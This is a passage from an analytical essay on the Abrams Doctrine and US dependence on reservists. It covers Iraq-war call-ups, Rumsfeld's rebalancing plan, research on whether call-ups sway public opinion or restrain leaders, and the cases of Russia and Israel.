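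The Army depended on reservists. According to the same article, 97 percent of its civil affairs forces, 85 percent of its medical brigades and 66 percent of its military police battalions were in the reserves. Cook (2023), in *Why Did the US Military Depend So Heavily on National Guard*, argues that combat units could not "move, shoot, or communicate" without Guard or Reserve units. At annual training in 2003, a sergeant major told her that her own new battalion was going to "the sandbox", and it had mobilized by October. She attributes the dependence partly to laws that put critical support units in the reserves, but the history of the 1970s suggests that the Army mostly chose this arrangement itself, with encouragement from Congress.

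Preparations for the invasion were hard to hide. Horoho (2006), in *Judicious and Prudent Access to Reserve Forces*, complains that the Army had to alert thousands of soldiers in advance and that this hindered diplomatic efforts to make Saddam Hussein comply with UN resolutions. Horoho, who worked for the Army, does not explain how, and visible preparations might instead have put pressure on Saddam. But the complaint is good evidence that dependence on reservists gave the public some warning. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, also objected to this dependence and in July 2003 told the services to reduce their need for early call-ups.

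### Repeated tours in a long war

The Gulf War call-up was large but brief. By Horoho's figures, the services mobilized an average of 115,000 reservists a year in the wars after 2001, and almost 600,000 in the first five years. By the mid-2010s the total was around 900,000. The average involuntary tour lasted 156 days in the Gulf War, more than 200 in the operations of the 1990s, and more than 355 after 2001, when some soldiers spent 18 months away from home. On these averages, reservists served more days in total in a single year of the later wars than in the whole Gulf War.

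Many reservists were called up more than once. Even before the invasion of Iraq, Government Executive reported that it was not unusual to find reservists who had been called up four or five times in ten years.

At the peak in 2005, roughly 40 percent of the American troops in Iraq were reservists. They included the 48th, 155th and 256th brigades, the three that had missed the Gulf War. Readiness at call-up mattered less this time because the Army knew months ahead when each brigade was due in Iraq, so it could call the brigade up early and train it first. The Army also had more need of reserve combat brigades. In 1990 it had been short of particular kinds of support unit but had combat brigades to spare, whereas the Iraq war required fresh brigades every year and the Army ran short of those as well. The Louisiana and Mississippi brigades were still in Iraq in August 2005 when Hurricane Katrina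 struck their home states.

Recruiting suffered. In fiscal 2005 the Army National Guard met about 80 percent of its recruiting goal and the Army Reserve about 84 percent, while the active Army reached 92 percent. The Guard had always drawn many recruits from soldiers leaving the active Army, and fewer of them now wanted a part-time job that might send them straight back to Iraq. Lieutenant General James Helmly, who commanded the Army Reserve, warned in a December 2004 memorandum that it was degenerating into a "broken" force. Larger bonuses helped the Guard recover by 2007.

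When reservists ran short during the Iraq war, the government changed its own rules and asked more of its regulars rather than shortening the war. The Pentagon had limited each reservist to a total of 24 months of involuntary service for the whole emergency, stricter than the law required, and by late 2006 many of the Guard's combat soldiers had used up much of that time. In January 2007 Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq. The next day Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, dropped the cumulative limit so that the services could call the same people up again, for no more than a year at a time. In April he lengthened the tours of active soldiers from 12 months to 15.

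Political pressure did build, as Jones had predicted in 2004. In the spring of 2007 Congress passed a bill with a timetable for withdrawal from Iraq. Bush vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. It is hard to say how much of the pressure came from reservists' families, since wider discontent with the war had just helped Democrats win both houses. American forces stayed in Iraq until the end of 2011 and in Afghanistan until 2021. I know of nothing in the sequence of decisions that suggests the wars would have lasted longer with an all-regular army, though it is possible.

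The call-ups kept these wars visible in towns that would otherwise have sent few soldiers. It is less clear how long people kept noticing. The farewell ceremonies of 2003 were already a "familiar tableau", according to Government Executive.

### Wars that no president proposed

Jones concluded that tying the active Army to the reserves had "little, if any, demonstrated effect on Presidential decision-making". In support, Jones quotes a list of interventions by presidents after Vietnam, including Lebanon, Grenada, Panama, Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia. No president is known to have cancelled a deployment because it required a call-up.

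The list is weaker evidence than it looks because Reagan and Bush sent troops into Lebanon, Grenada and Panama without using the call-up power. Those cases cannot show that a president would go ahead despite a call-up, and they fit the opposite view about as well, that presidents before 1990 kept to wars small enough for regulars. The Gulf War, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq are better evidence, because presidents called up reservists and went ahead each time.

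A defender of the doctrine can reply that these are all wars that happened, and that a list of them leaves out any war the doctrine prevented. An adviser might consider sending 60,000 troops into a civil war, work out that it would take 40,000 reservists, and never raise the idea.

This is a sound objection to how critics count cases, but it can't support the doctrine by itself, because it would be just as true if no adviser had ever dropped such a plan. Similarly, the fourteen years without a call-up after 1976 may reflect restraint, or only the absence of a crisis like the one in Kuwait. Horoho noted in 2006 that the Army had mobilized some of its reservists every year since 1990. If fear of a call-up had restrained presidents before then, it no longer kept them from ordering smaller ones.

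Restraint sometimes leaves a record, as the arguments over calling up reservists for Vietnam did in 1966 and 1967. If a later administration rejected a war because it required a call-up, its planners probably left an estimate of the reservists needed alongside the rejected option. Such a document from any administration since 1973 would be stronger evidence for the Abrams Doctrine than another account of what Abrams intended.

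## Rumsfeld's attempt to need fewer call-ups, and what remains

On 29 March 2002, a year before the invasion of Iraq, Rumsfeld asked General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, why the Army kept such an overwhelming share of some kinds of unit in its reserves. Reynolds quotes Rumsfeld's complaint "that no matter what we do, we have to activate people". Rumsfeld thought this reliance on call-ups was a fault and tried to correct it, though a believer in the Abrams Doctrine would have called it a success.

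### Why the balance seemed wrong

That December the Department of Defense finished its *Review of Reserve Component Contributions to National Defense* (2002), which concluded that the balance between active and reserve forces was "not the best for the future". It attributed the heavy reliance on reservists to the Abrams Doctrine, the Total Force Policy, more frequent missions, and the cuts of the 1990s, which had shrunk the active forces by 36 percent and the reserves by 27 percent.

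Planners had put specialists such as civil affairs teams and air traffic controllers in the reserves because they expected a major war to require them only in its later phases, leaving time to call them up. The smaller operations of the 1990s unexpectedly required the same people, often repeatedly. The number of days reservists spent supporting military missions rose from 1.4 million in fiscal 1989 to nearly 13 million in 2001. The review's goal was for the active forces to be able to handle many routine and sudden tasks without reservists.

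In January 2003 Rumsfeld told an association of reserve officers that it made no sense to keep people in the reserves if they would be needed very early in a conflict, as Government Executive reported. He wanted to move their skills into the active force.

### The memorandum of 9 July 2003

By July 2003 the Army had 148,000 soldiers in Iraq, though it had planned for no more than 50,000 at that point. On 9 July Rumsfeld gave the services until the end of the month to draw up plans for rebalancing their forces, and called it "a matter of the utmost urgency". Under his planning rules, the services should be able to get through the first 15 days of a rapid operation without involuntary call-ups, and should not compel reservists to serve more than about one year in every six.

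The Los Angeles Times obtained the memorandum and reported in *Rumsfeld Plan Would Deemphasize Reserves* that Rumsfeld wanted to eliminate the need for early call-ups. Six months later, the Department of Defense's *Rebalancing Forces* (2004) spoke only of reducing that need. *The Total Force Policy and Effective Force* (Downey, 2004) adds that the services were not supposed to alert reservists before such an operation began. An operation that followed this rule would begin without the public warning that early alerts had given before the Iraq war.

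The first rule affected few people. Pentagon analysts modelled the first 15 days of a hypothetical operation and found that the services would have to call up about 9,000 reservists involuntarily, or about 1 percent of the 880,000 who then trained regularly. A larger operation would need more, but the estimate suggests that a government could remove the need for call-ups at the start of a modest war without rebuilding the whole force.

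The second rule meant that a service could use only about 17 percent of the reservists in any specialty each year. Suppose the Army needs 2,000 reserve military police every year and has 6,000. Each of them would serve one year in three. To reduce that to one year in six, the Army would have to find 1,000 of them elsewhere each year or enlarge its reserve pool to 12,000. The larger pool would be fairer to each reservist, but the Army would depend on call-ups just as much as before.

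Some specialties were already far over the limit. Under the second rule, the services could have used about 34 percent of each specialty in the first two years after September 2001. They had called up 56 percent of reserve civil affairs officers, 69 percent of enlisted reservists in law enforcement and 86 percent of those who guarded military installations.

### What the services changed

The services converted or moved about 10,000 military positions in fiscal 2003 and planned about 20,000 more in 2004. The 2005 budget paid for another 20,000. But many of these changes took place within the active force or within the reserves, so the totals are a poor measure of how many jobs moved from the reserves to the active force.

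| Kind of change | Examples from the Pentagon's plans | Effect on the need for call-ups |
|---|---|---|
| From the reserves to the active force | The Navy turned 525 reserve positions into active ones for medics who serve with Marine combat units. It also kept an active construction battalion and disbanded several reserve construction units instead. | Lower |
| Within the active force | The Army planned to convert 5,600 lower-priority positions to chemical defence, military police, bridging, firefighting, medical care, fuel, water, mortuary affairs and transport. | Lower |
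| Within the reserves | The Army National Guard converted 2,000 field artillery positions to military police. | About the same, but more people share the work |

The Marines also created active-duty companies to direct naval gunfire and air strikes, a job only reservists had done before. Regulars would hold 55 percent of these positions.

The Army, which depended most on reservists, converted positions slowly and mostly within one component. It planned to complete only 3,000 of its 5,600 active conversions by the end of fiscal 2005 and the rest by 2009. It was also adding reserve positions in several of the same specialties, so it could end up with more regulars and more reservists in them.

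The Pentagon also tried to avoid compulsory call-ups without moving any positions. By its own account, contractors, allied troops and foreign workers reduced the need for reserve support soldiers in the second rotation to Iraq by 35 percent. The Navy kept three reserve patrol aircraft overseas, crewed entirely by volunteers, and the Air Force drew 15 to 25 percent of its expeditionary capability from reserve volunteers.

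### Speed and fairness against cost and consent

Most reserve units took one to three months to mobilize, and Army officials told the Los Angeles Times that a force would have to be almost entirely active to be ready for war in 15 days. Other defence officials replied that many reserve units could move much faster than Rumsfeld thought. The Pentagon's slow approval of requests caused some of the delay. Before November 2002, it could take 123 days from the start of a request for reservists to their mobilization. A year later the Pentagon had cut this to 93 days by approving requests faster, while still giving reservists a month's notice.

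Supporters also argued that repeated call-ups were unfair to reservists, their families and their employers. The Department of Defense found that this burden fell heavily on a few specialties. The services had called up roughly 300,000 reservists for the wars since September 2001, about 16,000 of them more than once, and had extended the call-ups of about 30,000 others from one year to two.

Cost was the main argument for leaving the jobs where they were. Officials who opposed the plan said that an active civil affairs unit cost as much as three reserve ones, partly because reservists already had useful skills from civilian life. Reserve leaders also feared that the plan would make their forces irrelevant. Downey gave them good reason to worry. The drive to Baghdad in 2003 had taken about three weeks, and the ground war of 1991 even less. Reservists first alerted after the fighting began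 would miss the fighting in wars this short and arrive for the occupation.

Downey, an Army Reserve officer, also made the political case against the plan. If the Army could begin an operation without reservists, he wrote, a president could commit a division or more before most Americans felt any effect. But he did not think call-ups prevented wars, and said he knew of no case in which the constitutional process had made war less likely. He valued early call-ups because they gave the whole country a sense of urgency, which he thought would lead to decisive wars instead of small, drifting ones. His argument supports making a war public at the start, but gives little reason to think reservists restrain a president who wants to go to war.

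In December 2003 the Army War College held a workshop on the plan. *Rebalancing the Force* (Lindemann, Traylor and colleagues, 2003) reports that all 75 participants agreed the military had to keep its bond with the American people during a war. They were less sure what maintained that bond, or what ought to, so they could not say whether the Army should keep, revise or drop the Abrams Doctrine.

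Downey doubted that the Army would convert enough combat troops to become truly independent of its reserves. He estimated that it would have to turn at least a division's worth of active combat troops into support troops, losing a tenth or more of its ground combat power. The Army had just received a temporary increase in manpower and was using it to build more combat brigades.

The political argument returned when the Army planned to cut the National Guard from 350,000 soldiers to 315,000 by fiscal 2018 to keep more regulars. Cooper (2016), a lawyer in the Guard, warned in *Forgetting the Lessons of Vietnam* that the cut would make it easier for a president to go to war without winning over Congress and the public. He cited Somalia, where George H. W. Bush sent a force in 1992 that was small enough to need no reservists. Cooper thought that having to call some up would have made Bush explain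 the mission's purpose and build support for it.

Governors and members of Congress objected to the cuts, and a national commission advised against most of them. The Guard's authorized strength is now between the two figures. But Cooper was mainly defending the Guard's combat units, which the Army had managed without in 1990. Replacing reserve fuel companies or port battalions with active ones would reduce a president's need for call-ups more than cutting those combat units would.

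### Routine call-ups and the operational reserve

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan needed too many people for Rumsfeld to reduce call-ups much in the short run. In 2004 the Pentagon expected to keep 100,000 to 150,000 reservists on duty for the next three to five years. But the Pentagon could still make their service more predictable. A November 2003 military news report from DVIDS, *Predictability, Stability at Heart of Rotation Policy*, described a promise of at least 30 days' notice. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, later described a planned six-year cycle in which reservists would train intensively for a year, spend a year overseas and then have four years to recover.

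The reserves were changing from a strategic reserve, which stays at home until a major war, into an operational reserve, which the government uses routinely in rotation. Yarbrough (2026), in *Transforming the US Army Reserve for Protracted War*, dates the Army Reserve's transition to 2008, though the Army had already been using reservists this way for years.

The call-ups after 2001 were also split into much smaller orders than those for the Gulf War. The GAO counted 246 deployment orders to mobilize over 280,000 reservists, compared with fewer than ten to mobilize over 220,000 in 1991. The average order therefore covered about 1,100 people, down from more than 22,000. Orders this small may interest only the towns the reservists come from, rather than making national news as an order for 22,000 people does.

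Predictability probably also made call-ups less noticeable, even though total reserve service grew sharply, to about 62 million days in fiscal 2003. A hospital that knows two years ahead when its reserve nurses will leave can hire replacements and has little reason to complain to Congress. This helps the hospital and the nurses, but it also removes some of the surprise and inconvenience that are supposed to make a president hesitate.

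Downey found Rumsfeld's rule on predictable service more disturbing than the 15-day rule. He argued that wars are unpredictable, so a government can promise reservists a regular schedule only if it intends to fight regularly.

### Schneider's strategic reserve

By 2020 some critics wanted to rebuild a strategic reserve. Schneider (2020), in *Moving Beyond Total Force*, argued that two decades of rotations had turned the reserves into an "active-duty light". Reservists had to train to active standards and spend more time in uniform, and those who chose more flexible arrangements risked missing promotion. The services had gained a force that could deploy alongside regulars, but they were wasting its members' civilian skills.

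Schneider, a Hoover Institution fellow and Air Force reservist, helped process responses when the Air Force looked for reservists with experience in software, venture capital and innovation. More than 150 people answered, including company founders and executives, and most had reserve jobs that did not use these skills. She also describes her husband, an airline pilot with an MBA who was in the Individual Ready Reserve in March 2020. Within two weeks of volunteering for pandemic work, he was on full-time duty, and he later led a project on wearable devices that could detect COVID-19.

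She proposed that the services enlarge the Individual Ready Reserve, which does not count towards the end strength that Congress sets for the reserves. They would also assign people to projects that suited them instead of fixed positions, and keep a database of skills and contact details to find volunteers in a crisis. She wanted this pool to exist alongside the operational reserve and help the United States compete with China.

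Schneider's strategic reserve would not restore the political check associated with the Abrams Doctrine. The old strategic reserve was a large force that a president had to call up in a visible emergency. Hers would consist largely of specialists who volunteer individually, some working from home. This arrangement might well produce better software, but the public would find their service even harder to notice than a scheduled rotation.

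### What the Army still cannot do without reservists

The Army's overall dependence on the Guard and Army Reserve does not seem to have fallen since Rumsfeld's memorandum. Reynolds gives figures for fiscal 2002 that put roughly two-thirds of the Army's support forces in those two components. The Congressional Budget Office's 2021 estimates were slightly higher, but they used a broader definition of support, so the share may not have risen.

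A 1993 agreement had made the Guard mainly a combat reserve and concentrated the Army Reserve on support. Yarbrough, an Army Reserve officer, writes that the Army Reserve's roles and structure have changed little since 2008. It still has 59 percent of the Army's quartermaster units, which supply fuel, water and other necessities, 44 percent of its transportation units, and nearly half of its manoeuvre support, which includes engineers and military police. The Guard also has support units, so the combined reserve shares are higher.

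Several of these units would have to leave very early in a large war. Yarbrough names bulk fuel units and those that open a theatre of war, for example by getting its ports and supply routes working. Plans may require some reserve units within the first 30 days, or even before the deployment officially begins. The secretary of defense would have to waive the normal 30 days' notice to call them up that fast. The problem Rumsfeld complained of in 2002 therefore remains, although his first rule covered rapid operations, which can be much smaller than the wars Yarbrough has in mind.

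The Army is now reorganizing again, under the Army Transformation Initiative. Yarbrough mentions efforts to reduce the brigades that advise foreign armies, in both the active force and the Guard, and discusses possible cuts to combat brigades. He does not describe any large transfer of early support units to the active force. In August 2026 he was still recommending one, and he suggested moving some light combat units into the reserves to make room. His account of the problem is more credible because his proposal would take some of the most important units away from his own component.

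The administration wants 15,000 extra regulars in 2027, more than the 9,000 early call-ups the Pentagon estimated in 2004. If the Army put them in the right support units, it could probably begin a modest operation without compelling reservists to serve. But it might choose combat troops over truck drivers, given what it did with its extra soldiers in 2004.

But Yarbrough expects that a large, long ground war against an enemy such as China would require at least a partial mobilization. Fighting one such war while deterring another would probably require a full one. The Army as now structured could not sustain either effort without reservists, and replacing them with regulars would take years. Even so, a president could begin a war of this size with a partial mobilization, then ask Congress for more people once the country was fighting.

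## Whether call-ups change public opinion or restrain leaders

A president who needs reservists for a large war has a political reason to hesitate only if he expects the call-up to turn the public against him. Political scientists have looked for this reaction in survey experiments and election returns, though they have studied drafts and casualties far more than reserve call-ups. One researcher has searched two centuries of international disputes for signs that conscription or large armies restrain governments.

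### A draft lowers support for war, but a call-up may not

The most direct test is a survey experiment by Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner (2022), in *Citizens to Soldiers*. They asked Americans about a military action and varied whether the troops would come from the standing volunteer force, a draft or a reserve mobilization. Such experiments assign the versions at random, so any difference in support between the groups should come from who fights. People who expected a draft supported the action less. A reserve mobilization did not lower support, even though it should affect more people than using regulars alone and suggest a larger war.

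This is a problem for the Abrams Doctrine, because a president has little to fear from a call-up that the public accepts. But the experiment measured support, not attention. A call-up might make people follow a war more closely and expect Congress to debate it, without making them oppose it.

Blankshain and colleagues also tested two common explanations of why the source of troops should matter. The first is that people object because they think the war will affect them or their families. Respondents who expected this did not support the war less, so it does not explain the effect of a draft in the experiment. The second is that a war that needs a draft will probably kill more people. Respondents who expected more casualties did support the war less, but the experiment did not randomly assign those expectations, and people who already disliked the war may have expected it to go badly. Much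 of the difference between the versions remained unexplained even after accounting for both, and the researchers suspect that norms and values matter.

Fairness may be one of these values. Kriner and Francis Shen had already run two experiments on the draft, which Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support* summarizes. In 2011 they asked about defending South Korea against a threatened invasion, and in 2014 about overthrowing a government that had sponsored an attack on an American base. A draft reduced support for both wars, though in the first survey the drop was clear only among Democrats. When the researchers added that the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally, Democrats' support at least partly recovered, while Republicans' support did not change significantly.

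Reservists volunteered, so the public may not see a call-up as unfair in the way it sees a draft. If so, the public's reaction depends more on whether the people called up had agreed to the risk than on how many lives the war disrupts. That would weaken any restraint that comes from disrupting volunteers' lives.

The evidence that a draft lowers support is fairly consistent. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) found experimentally that a draft lowered support, although they had considered that it might raise support by showing that the war was important. The evidence on reserve call-ups is thinner. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Faculty Spotlight on Lindsay Cohn* (2018), Cohn and Blankshain surveyed 1,000 people in the first phase of their research. An experiment that divided 1,000 people evenly into three groups would have a margin of error of nearly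 8 percentage points on the difference in support between any two groups, so it would usually fail to detect a 5-point drop caused by a call-up.

An imagined war also puts nobody at risk. A survey respondent can say that a call-up might affect her family and still answer as a citizen judging a policy, whereas a mother whose son has received his orders may feel differently. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) lists several studies in which a draft reduced support for war, or otherwise changed political preferences, among potential conscripts and their parents. Some of these studies used the Vietnam draft lottery, which set young men's risk of being drafted by their date of birth. Personal risk may therefore affect opinion considerably when it is large and real, even if the effect is barely visible in a survey of the whole public. Reservists' families face that kind of risk during a call-up,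 but they are a small part of the electorate.

### Casualties and call-ups in the 2004 election

Votes are a better measure than survey answers of how much a war hurts a politician. In *The Electoral Cost of War*, Karol and Miguel (2007) estimated how the change in George W. Bush's vote share from 2000 to 2004 varied across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., with the number of people from each who had been killed or wounded in Iraq.

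By election day there were about 10,000 such casualties, and states averaged 3.39 per 100,000 people. Each additional casualty per 100,000 people reduced Bush's share of the vote by about 0.6 percentage points, so his share fell by about 2 points in a state with the average casualty rate. Karol and Miguel estimate that without this effect he would have won 52.6 percent of the national vote instead of 50.8, and would also have carried New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

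Karol and Miguel checked whether states with many casualties were turning against Bush for some other reason. The result held when they controlled for unemployment, population change and the share of veterans in each state. They also added casualties from about nine months after the election, which could not have changed anyone's vote. If a hidden difference between the states had produced the pattern, these later casualties should have appeared to hurt Bush too, but they had almost no relationship with his vote.

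Karol and Miguel found that call-ups had no clear effect on Bush's vote once they accounted for casualties. This surprised them, since call-ups had affected far more families than casualties had. Reservists made up nearly a quarter of the dead, but a reservist's death did not reduce Bush's vote any more than a regular's did.

The estimate for call-ups was slightly negative. It implies that Bush lost about 0.005 percentage points for each additional reservist called up per 100,000 people. With 150,000 reservists on duty, or about 50 for every 100,000 Americans, he would have lost about a quarter of a point, although the uncertainty in the estimate allows for a loss of anywhere from almost nothing to about half a point. By comparison, he lost about 2.5 points for each additional death per 100,000 people. On these rough figures, a state would have had to send about 500 more reservists to hurt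 Bush as much as one more death did.

Comparing states cannot reveal a reaction that was the same everywhere. Suppose seeing reservists leave on the national news had lowered Bush's vote share by two points in every state. States with many call-ups would then have moved no further against him than states with few, and the comparison would have shown no effect. Karol and Miguel acknowledge that, for the same reason, they cannot rule out that the war as a whole helped Bush nationally, for instance by making voters think more about terrorism, while casualties hurt him locally.

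The casualty effect was close to zero in the South and much larger elsewhere. It was also larger in states Bush had lost in 2000 than in those he had won. A call-up that draws heavily on places where a president is popular may therefore lose him less support than its size suggests.

Karol and Miguel also tested the effect of deaths within each of 3,112 counties and within local media markets, the areas that share the same television stations. Neither had a detectable effect once they accounted for the state's total deaths. The likely explanation is that news of a death spread across the state, since 48 percent of the newspaper articles about a dead soldier in his home state came from papers outside his media market. Voters seem to have reacted to news of their state's losses, wherever in the state the soldier had lived. This does not fit especially well with the idea that a war becomes politically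 damaging when people lose their own neighbours. But the average county had about 92,000 people, so even a strong reaction among one soldier's friends and relatives would have been hard to detect.

### A different result for 2008

In her doctoral dissertation, *Is the Abrams Doctrine Valid?*, Rough (2011) reached a conclusion more favourable to the doctrine. She compared communities' voting patterns with the mobilization of their local Army National Guard soldiers. Communities with more mobilization voted less Republican in 2008, which she interpreted as lower support for the war.

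The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In November 2004 the war was twenty months old, and many call-ups were recent. By 2008 many reservists had served more than one tour. Voters may not hold a first deployment against the president, but may turn sharply against his party when reservists are sent again three years later. This remains unsettled because nobody has applied the same method to both elections.

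The effect of a call-up on voters may be too local to show in statewide results. Suppose a town of 10,000 people, in a state of five million, sends a Guard company of 150. If the call-up moved the town's vote by five points, the state's vote would move by one hundredth of a point. Karol and Miguel tested call-ups only at the state level, so they could have missed such effects in many towns. But an effect this local would hardly concern a president unless a great many towns reacted in the same way.

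Casualties could also explain part of the difference. Places that send more soldiers tend to lose more of them, and Karol and Miguel's estimate for call-ups excludes any votes lost through casualties.

The 2008 Republican vote is also a doubtful measure of what people thought of the war. Voters could punish Bush himself for the call-ups in 2004, but he was not running in 2008. They could punish only his party, and they had other reasons to do so, including the financial crisis that had broken out two months before the election. If the towns that sent Guard units were also the ones where factories were closing, some of the apparent reaction to the call-ups was a reaction to the economy.

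Rough also did an ethnographic case study and found that the public did not really distinguish Guard soldiers from regulars. This agrees with Karol and Miguel's finding that reservists' deaths hurt Bush no more than those of regulars. It also suggests a narrower version of the Abrams Doctrine, in which people react to deployments from their own area, whether the soldiers are reservists or regulars. Reservists would then matter only because they live in so many more places than regulars, who are concentrated around large bases. A force designed for this effect would spread its units widely, and a full-time unit in a small town might do as well as a reserve one.

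### Costs that people may not connect to a war

A call-up can harm communities without changing how they vote. Coyne, Hall and colleagues (2014) found in *A Hidden Cost of War* that the mobilization of reservists after the 2003 invasion of Iraq significantly lengthened the time American emergency services took to reach accidents. Many reservists have specialized skills that an employer cannot easily replace, and legal restrictions made the problem worse. These probably include the federal law that entitles returning reservists to their old jobs, because an ambulance service that must take a paramedic back in a year cannot offer her replacement a permanent job.

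This is good evidence that call-ups harm people well beyond the reservists' own families. But someone who waits longer for an ambulance can't know that the missing paramedic is in Iraq. The delay shows up only in statistics covering many accidents. Such harm can be serious and still put no pressure on a president, because the people who suffer it don't know that he caused it.

Local officials are more likely to make the connection. A fire chief knows who has left and why, and can complain to a member of Congress. But no study described here tests whether such complaints have made a president less willing to go to war.

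### Conscription, large forces and conflict since 1816

The belief that a state's way of recruiting soldiers affects how readily it fights goes back at least to Immanuel Kant. In 1795 he argued that standing armies make war too easy, and that ordinary people oppose war because they bear its burdens. States have since used nearly every kind of recruitment, so researchers can examine whether those that exposed more of their people to military service started fewer conflicts.

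Earlier studies of conscription had conflicting results. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James found in 2008 that two states were less likely to go to war with each other if both had conscription. Margulies, of the United States Military Academy, doubts that the reason is leaders deferring to their own citizens. If it were, conscription should restrain a state against every opponent, including those with volunteer forces. Two conscripting states may instead deter each other, because each can see that the other is prepared for a long war.

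Margulies also thought most earlier research had measured the wrong thing. A country can have conscription even though most eligible people never serve. Denmark drafts only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group, and during the Vietnam War more than 57 percent of eligible American men legally avoided service. He therefore added the military participation rate, the share of the population serving in the armed forces. A high rate means more voters have a friend or relative who might be hurt, which could make leaders cautious. But it also gives leaders a larger force, which could make them more confident of winning.

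His data cover 177 states from 1816 to 2011, and his main models use 10,781 observations, each for one country in one year. He recorded whether the country started a militarized dispute that year, anything from a threat to a war, and then repeated the analysis for disputes that involved force. He mostly compares each country with itself in other years, and adjusts for worldwide changes from year to year and for the country's neighbours, alliances, recent wars, lost territory, system of government and military strength. He used recruitment figures from before the year of each dispute so that a draft introduced in response to a war would not look like its cause.

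Conscription by itself made no clear difference. But for each additional 1 percent of its population in uniform (its participation rate), a country was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to start a forceful dispute in a given year. The raw counts show the same tendency. The table below treats a participation rate as high if it is above 2.12 percent, the top 5 percent of cases.

| Participation rate | Recruitment | Country-years | Forceful disputes started | Disputes per 100 country-years |
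|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Conscription | 616 | 212 | 34 |
| High | Volunteers | 89 | 14 | 16 |
| Normal | Conscription | 8,047 | 1,078 | 13 |
| Normal | Volunteers | 4,966 | 570 | 11 |

One result is only weak evidence that conscription restrains leaders, because it depends on levels of military participation that are rare. As the share of people in uniform rose, the risk of a forceful dispute increased much less steeply for conscripting states than for those that relied on volunteers. The difference appears only when the share exceeds about 4 percent, and in more than 97 percent of country-years it was 3 percent or less. At 10 percent, the model predicts a risk above 97 percent with volunteers and below 25 percent with conscripts, but no country has ever put 10 percent of its people in uniform with volunteers alone.

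The United States, at around 0.5 percent, is far below that level. Using 2011 figures, Margulies estimates that the country had a 22 percent chance of starting a forceful dispute in a year, and that conscription would have raised this to 24.5 percent. Both estimates have margins of about 12 points either way, so the difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

### The problem of threatened states

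Countries in danger build larger armed forces and also get into more fights. Israel started an average of 1.13 forceful disputes a year, compared with 0.159 for all countries. It has had large armed forces and conscription throughout its history, but it has also had hostile neighbours, so its record alone cannot show whether conscription affects how often a country starts disputes.

Comparing a country with itself over time controls for constant threats but not for changing ones. Suppose a peaceful country sees its neighbour arming. It introduces conscription, doubles its army, and attacks three years later because it expects to be attacked. The threat caused both the conscription and the attack, and public dislike of the draft may even have delayed the war, but the data would show a country that became more aggressive after it began conscripting. Margulies's controls for recent wars and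 lost territory capture some threats of this kind, but neither would capture a neighbour's rearmament.

Threats can lead governments both to conscript and to start disputes. Margulies points out that this makes any restraining effect of conscription harder to find, so evidence of one would have been impressive. For the same reason, finding no effect is weaker evidence against restraint than it seems. If conscription made governments 3 percentage points less likely to start a dispute, but the threats that led them to conscript made them 5 points more likely to, conscripting states would still start more disputes than other states. Margulies calls his results "a strong rebuke" to the argument for restraint. They rule out an effect strong enough to overcome these threats in ordinary circumstances, but a smaller one could still exist.

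Margulies also looked at democracies alone, where leaders should have most reason to fear their citizens, and found no restraint there either. Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, however, presents a mathematical model in which citizens vary in what they gain from a war and what they would lose by serving. The model predicts that conscription leads to more wars than a volunteer force does if leaders need only weak support to start one, but to fewer if they need strong support. Democracies should be closer to the second case, but perhaps even their leaders need little support to start the small disputes that make up most of Margulies's data.

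The same feature of the data limits its use as a test of the Abrams Doctrine. A navy can seize a ship or exchange fire with a neighbour without calling up anyone, whereas the doctrine concerns wars too large for regulars alone. Margulies's participation rate also counts only full-time personnel, so a state with a small regular army and a huge reserve has a low rate even if it cannot fight for a week without reservists. He therefore tests a related idea, that leaders are more careful when more of their people are exposed to war, and his findings make it harder to assume that reserve forces make leaders more careful in this way.

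### What leaders expect from the public

None of this research observes a leader deciding whether to go to war. It assumes that the force depends on reservists and that the government must order a call-up, and it bears mainly on the third link in the chain, a burden that many citizens notice. Call-ups clearly impose burdens, but it is less clear that many people notice them and blame the president, since only Rough's result for 2008 suggests this.

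The fourth link requires leaders to foresee a reaction and change their plans. In a 2005 study of operations from Somalia to Iraq, Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych of RAND wrote that a lack of majority support had not hindered presidents from undertaking military operations and did not seem likely to in future. Margulies notes that by late 1967 more Americans agreed than disagreed that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, yet the war continued for another five years. So a president might fight a war even if a call-up turned people against it. But these examples, like the record of call-ups since 1990, include only wars that presidents chose to fight. Asking former officials in an experiment how the need for a call-up would change their advice would test anticipation more directly than another survey of voters.

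Whether call-ups change public opinion is a separate question from whether leaders believe they do. A president who wrongly expects outrage will hesitate just as much as one who is right. Lyndon Johnson never learned how the country would have reacted to a call-up in 1965. A president who has seen that reserve call-ups lost Bush few votes has less reason to hesitate, even if the next war turns out differently.

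Beliefs about which kind of mobilization is politically risky have changed since Johnson's time. Cohn told the U.S. Naval War College that American leaders during Vietnam thought a draft would disturb society less than calling up reservists, because it took young people rather than people with families and businesses. She said people now think a draft would be politically explosive but do not see mobilizing the Guard and Reserve as a problem. If presidents share this view, needing reservists restrains them less than it restrained Johnson, even though the Army now depends on its reserves far more than it did then.

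## Russia and Israel as tests of armies that depend on call-ups

Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022 without calling up reservists, although his army's planners had expected a call-up before a war of that size. Lyndon Johnson had done much the same in 1965. Israel called up about 300,000 reservists within two days of Hamas's attack in October 2023 and was still relying on them three years later. Both countries needed reservists for front-line fighting as well as support.

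### Why the Russian invasion force was short of infantry

Between 2008 and 2012 Russia tried to replace its old conscript army with a smaller standing force. Its leaders thought the new army was too small for a large war, so from 2013 they added brigades and divisions again, but they did not recruit enough soldiers to fill them. Kofman and Lee (2022), in *Not Built for Purpose*, call the result a partial-mobilization force. The units had their equipment, and planners assumed the government would call up the missing soldiers in a crisis with NATO.

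Kofman and Lee give the example of a brigade with 3,500 positions that might have only 2,500 soldiers in peacetime. About 30 percent of those soldiers would be one-year conscripts, whom the government could not normally send abroad, so at most 1,700 could deploy. Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the combined ground forces, paratroopers and naval infantry were available for the invasion.

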